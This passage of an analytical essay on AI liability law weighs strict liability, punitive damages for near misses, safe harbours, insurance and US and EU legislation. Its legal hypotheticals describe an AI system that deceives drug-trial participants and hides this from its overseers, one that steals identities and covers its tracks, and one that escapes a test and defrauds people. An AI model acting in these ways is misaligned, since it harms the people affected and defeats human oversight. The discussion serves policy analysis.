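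He also argues that the system may not make companies pay the right amount for the harm they do, because courts award very different sums for similar harms. Court records support his claim that awards vary, but his conclusion doesn't follow for a solvent, risk-neutral company, which responds to the average payment. The conclusion fits smaller developers better, because they can't pay the largest awards.

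Ball's best historical evidence is from the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft makers, day-care centres and town governments struggled to afford liability insurance or could not get it. He blames the uncertainty that the courts had created. Viscusi found that insurers' losses were also high at the time, so a rise in the average cost of liability was probably part of the problem.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that judges and juries may lack technical knowledge, but note that courts can use expert witnesses and industry standards. They argue that deciding one case at a time lets courts respond to new technology without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Ramakrishnan adds that judges can dismiss weak claims before they reach a jury. This would make liability more predictable, but would also reduce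 the average payment if judges dismissed some good claims.

Ball's point about wealthy defendants is harder to answer. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent, which ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus injured someone, the victim's lawyer would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, whoever was most at fault. When liability depends on a defendant's wealth, a developer gains less from being careful, although it may also choose its customers more carefully. The suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers are an extreme example of that response.

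### Strict liability and payment for near misses

Weil proposes two ways to fix developers' incentive to invest in safety. Strict liability would make developers pay for ordinary harm without a jury having to decide how much testing was enough. Punitive damages would address the risk of catastrophes too large for any company to pay for or insure against. A developer would owe them when its system did limited harm in a way that showed it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

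In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives another $20 million.

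The $2 billion award gives the right incentive only if every deployment with that risk leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To restore the incentive, courts would have to award $20 billion, which many developers could not pay. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if such cases are unlikely.

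The awards would also be hard to predict because they depend on a jury's estimate of a tiny probability. If a third of juries put the risk at 0.02 percent, a third at 0.2 percent and a third at 2 percent, they would award $200 million, $2 billion and $20 billion. The average of $7.4 billion would be nearly four times the middle award. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. But a regulator's mistaken estimate would not usually leave one company owing $20 billion.

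Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change that requirement, but they could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of punitive awards. The Supreme Court has said these awards should seldom exceed a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times compensation.

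Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for harm while other people receive many of the benefits. A developer might stop its model from writing security software because a few users could misuse the software, even if it would protect many more people. Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer could keep the money and still block the software. The government would have to pay for particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that it has the expertise.

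Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much negligence law can cover. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask only whether AI developers used established safety methods, which gives companies little reason to invent better ones. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find that releasing a dangerous model was itself negligent, because society doesn't accept that risk the way it accepts the risk of driving. If Weil is right, negligence law wouldn't cover harm from future risks that nobody yet knows how to prevent, and even perfectly predictable courts would leave developers with too little reason to study those risks.

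### A model in which liability pushes both ways

Liability can also affect safety spending by making AI less profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Both the supplier and the businesses can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents less common. In the main version, only the businesses bear the cost of accidents. The supplier still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

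An extension makes the supplier liable as well. Its liability for each unit sold has one part that safety training can reduce, b_p, and another that remains however much training anyone does, a_p. The incentive to invest in safety then depends on the product

(1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p)

where a is the businesses' other costs, w is the cost of running the model, and b is the part of the businesses' own accident costs that training can reduce. New liability increases the second bracket because training now saves more money. It reduces the first because the product becomes less profitable and the businesses sell less of it.

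Suppose the two brackets start at 0.5 and 0.020. If the supplier's new liability has a reducible part of 0.005 and an unavoidable part of 0.05, their product rises by 12.5 percent and companies invest more in safety. If the unavoidable part is 0.15 instead, the product falls by 12.5 percent and they invest less.

In the accident model, a developer that often paid for injuries it didn't cause had higher costs but the same incentive to invest in safety. In Tsoy's model, those payments would also reduce safety investment, because the developer can't avoid them. This gives some support to concerns about erratic courts, but only where the errors raise the average payment. Companies in the model respond to average costs, so a wider spread of awards with the same average would not change their safety investment.

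Tsoy also finds that splitting existing liability between the supplier and the businesses would not affect safety, because the supplier would pass its share on through higher fees. Tsoy assumes that accident costs are small compared with profits and leaves out catastrophes, so the model applies better to bad advice from a chatbot than to the harms that concern Weil and Ramakrishnan.

### What the proposals would do to payments

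| Proposal | Average payment | Spread of payments | Main weakness as a safety incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Rises, because careful developers also pay | Uncertainty about fault disappears, but awards still vary | Some developers can't pay |
| Safe harbour for certified developers | Falls sharply | Falls, apart from disputes over exceptions | Little reward for exceeding the standard |
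| Damage cap | Falls | Falls | Ignores the largest harms |
| Comparable-case guidance | Probably falls | Falls | Needs earlier cases |
| Compulsory insurance | Becomes a premium | Falls for the developer | The premium may not depend on care |
| Fixed regulatory penalties | Rises by a limited amount | Changes little | The penalty may be too small |

Ramakrishnan proposes a milder alternative to strict liability. If a model behaved in a plainly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care. The proposal would make liability for such behaviour more likely and easier to foresee, and would make victims less dependent on technical experts, many of whom have ties to the leading companies.

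A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Certified developers could not be sued over other people's misuse of their models unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable in other cases, such as when a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

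Joining would be voluntary, so the plan can demand only as much safety as developers will accept to avoid being sued. In the running example, a developer that faces error-free strict liability has total costs of at least $33.0 million, so it would accept a certificate that required up to that much in safeguards. If limited assets, reversals and delay had cut its average payment to $72 million, staying out would cost only $22.8 million, and it would refuse a certificate that required the best level of $23.0 million. Weaker liability therefore reduces the level of safety that the safe harbour can require. Unpredictable liability may raise that level, because risk-averse managers would accept stricter standards in return for certainty.

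Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that certified companies would have less reason to exceed the required standards, which could freeze safety practice while it is still immature. Ball would address this by licensing several certifiers, which could compete and try out new methods. Competing certifiers might also attract customers by setting weaker requirements, so the approach depends heavily on whether the commission would notice and revoke their licences. The exceptions also leave some uncertainty, since a jury could still have to decide what counts as gross negligence.

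In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball criticises the "casino dynamics" of tort cases and suggests using contracts instead. AI systems would negotiate how the developer and each business customer shared the risks, and developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. This would make costs more predictable for both sides, but bystanders don't sign the contract, so lawmakers would have to make sure the scheme compensated them. Ball says the scheme would probably not cover catastrophes, and thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to guard against them.

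Damage caps have a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators and requires them to carry insurance. Kierans and colleagues think a similar limit could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. Weil objects that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of unlimited capability. With a $20 billion cap, a developer that created a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe would expect to pay only $40 million in damages, although the expected harm would be $2 billion. The cap would make no difference to a developer with less than $20 billion, since it could not pay more than that.

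In experiments, showing jurors awards from comparable cases reduced the number of extreme awards, but it worked best for familiar injuries. No jury has yet decided a chatbot injury case, so courts would have no closely comparable awards to show. Once juries had made a few, those first awards could influence many later ones, even if the amounts were wrong.

Fixed penalties are the easiest costs to predict. In June 2025, New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, proposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue that year, or $10 million in less than seven hours. A law with such small penalties could still matter, because courts treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. A clear rule with a modest fine could therefore make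 the standard of care more predictable, while most of the financial pressure came from lawsuits.

### Can insurers turn erratic verdicts into a steady price?

An insurer takes on many companies' risks and charges each a regular premium. A developer that can't predict what a jury will do in five years can still compare this year's premium with the cost of another safeguard. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could influence companies more reliably than the distant possibility of a lawsuit. Weil would require developers to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Under this proposal, a developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model.

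A steady insurance premium gives a developer a reason to invest in safeguards only if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that audited their customers, paid for safety research and refused to cover dangerous practices. It also describes insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if the law required developers to buy insurance.

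Existing insurance policies probably cover most small accidents involving AI because they don't exclude them, but insurers have begun to add AI exclusions as losses grow. Trout says that policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, so if one flaw leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays $5 million in total. A developer that is well insured against ordinary claims can therefore have almost no protection from a disaster.

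Few companies build frontier models, which makes their risks hard to pool. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. Expected claims are $1 billion a year, so each developer would pay $200 million a year plus a share of the insurer's costs. The insurer would need 20 years of premiums to pay for one loss, and there is a 63 percent chance of at least one loss in that time. It would therefore need large reserves from other sources, and would charge developers for holding them.

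Insurers could not quickly learn the right price from experience either. If each developer's true risk of a loss were 1 percent a year, the five would have a 37 percent chance of going 20 years without one. At 0.1 percent, the chance would be 90 percent. Twenty years without a loss would therefore give an insurer only weak evidence about whether to charge $200 million or $20 million, and by then the models it started with would be long out of date. Because the law is unsettled, the insurer must also guess what courts will award.

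Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. In mid-2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay for a loss of that size themselves, but it would probably bankrupt the smaller start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster. Insurance could therefore provide money that a start-up lacks, while at the largest companies it would improve safety mainly through the insurer's monitoring.

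He recommends a law that requires insurance only for catastrophes and encourages developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which they would own together. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one company's disaster. The law would not let a developer use an insurer that it owned alone, because that would leave the risk with the developer. A single insurer would also have less reason to cut prices to win customers. But its income would come from a handful of developers, who might resist paying for strict inspections of themselves.

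### American bills and the new European directive

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, require frontier developers to disclose how they guard against dangerous uses of their models, as Ramakrishnan explains. The laws also cover model behavior that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A jury can compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan, so publication may make fault easier to predict, but it may also tempt developers to promise little in their plans.

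Other bills would change liability itself. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, addresses cases in which an AI system does wrong and no human is clearly to blame. It was before a state Senate committee in June 2025. In Weil's example, a user tells a system to start a profitable internet business, and the system steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The victims could sue the developer without proving carelessness, but they would have to show that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

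Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these, the Rhode Island bill would let a jury presume that an AI system had the state of mind the jury would infer from the same behaviour in a human, unless the developer showed otherwise. The bill would remove disputes about how much testing was enough, but create new ones about what a human's state of mind would have been.

California's SB 813 took the opposite approach. It offered protection from liability to developers that met standards set by outside organisations. In a June 2025 article in AI Frontiers, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote that legislators, most of them in the states, were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills. He argued that a patchwork of vague state rules would be hardest on small developers, which can't afford large legal departments, and he wanted Congress to prevent such a patchwork. The House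 of Representatives had just passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate removed it in July.

Weil replied that strict liability avoids most of the patchwork problem, because a developer has the same reason to prevent harm in every state and no state-specific rules to follow. Jury awards and caps on damages would still vary by state.

The European Union has settled more of its liability rules in advance through the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability for defective software, but only for products that reach the market after that date, so the first judgments under it may be years away.

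The directive makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, a rule that resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence cases. A developer could therefore lose a case by withholding its test results, but a developer that never ran the tests would have no results to disclose.

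The directive may raise the average payment, because it also removes member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective products. Payments should still vary less than in the United States, since the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. Developers will have less certainty about claims that depend on fault, because each country's own negligence law continues to apply. A separate AI Liability Directive would have set common rules for these claims, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.
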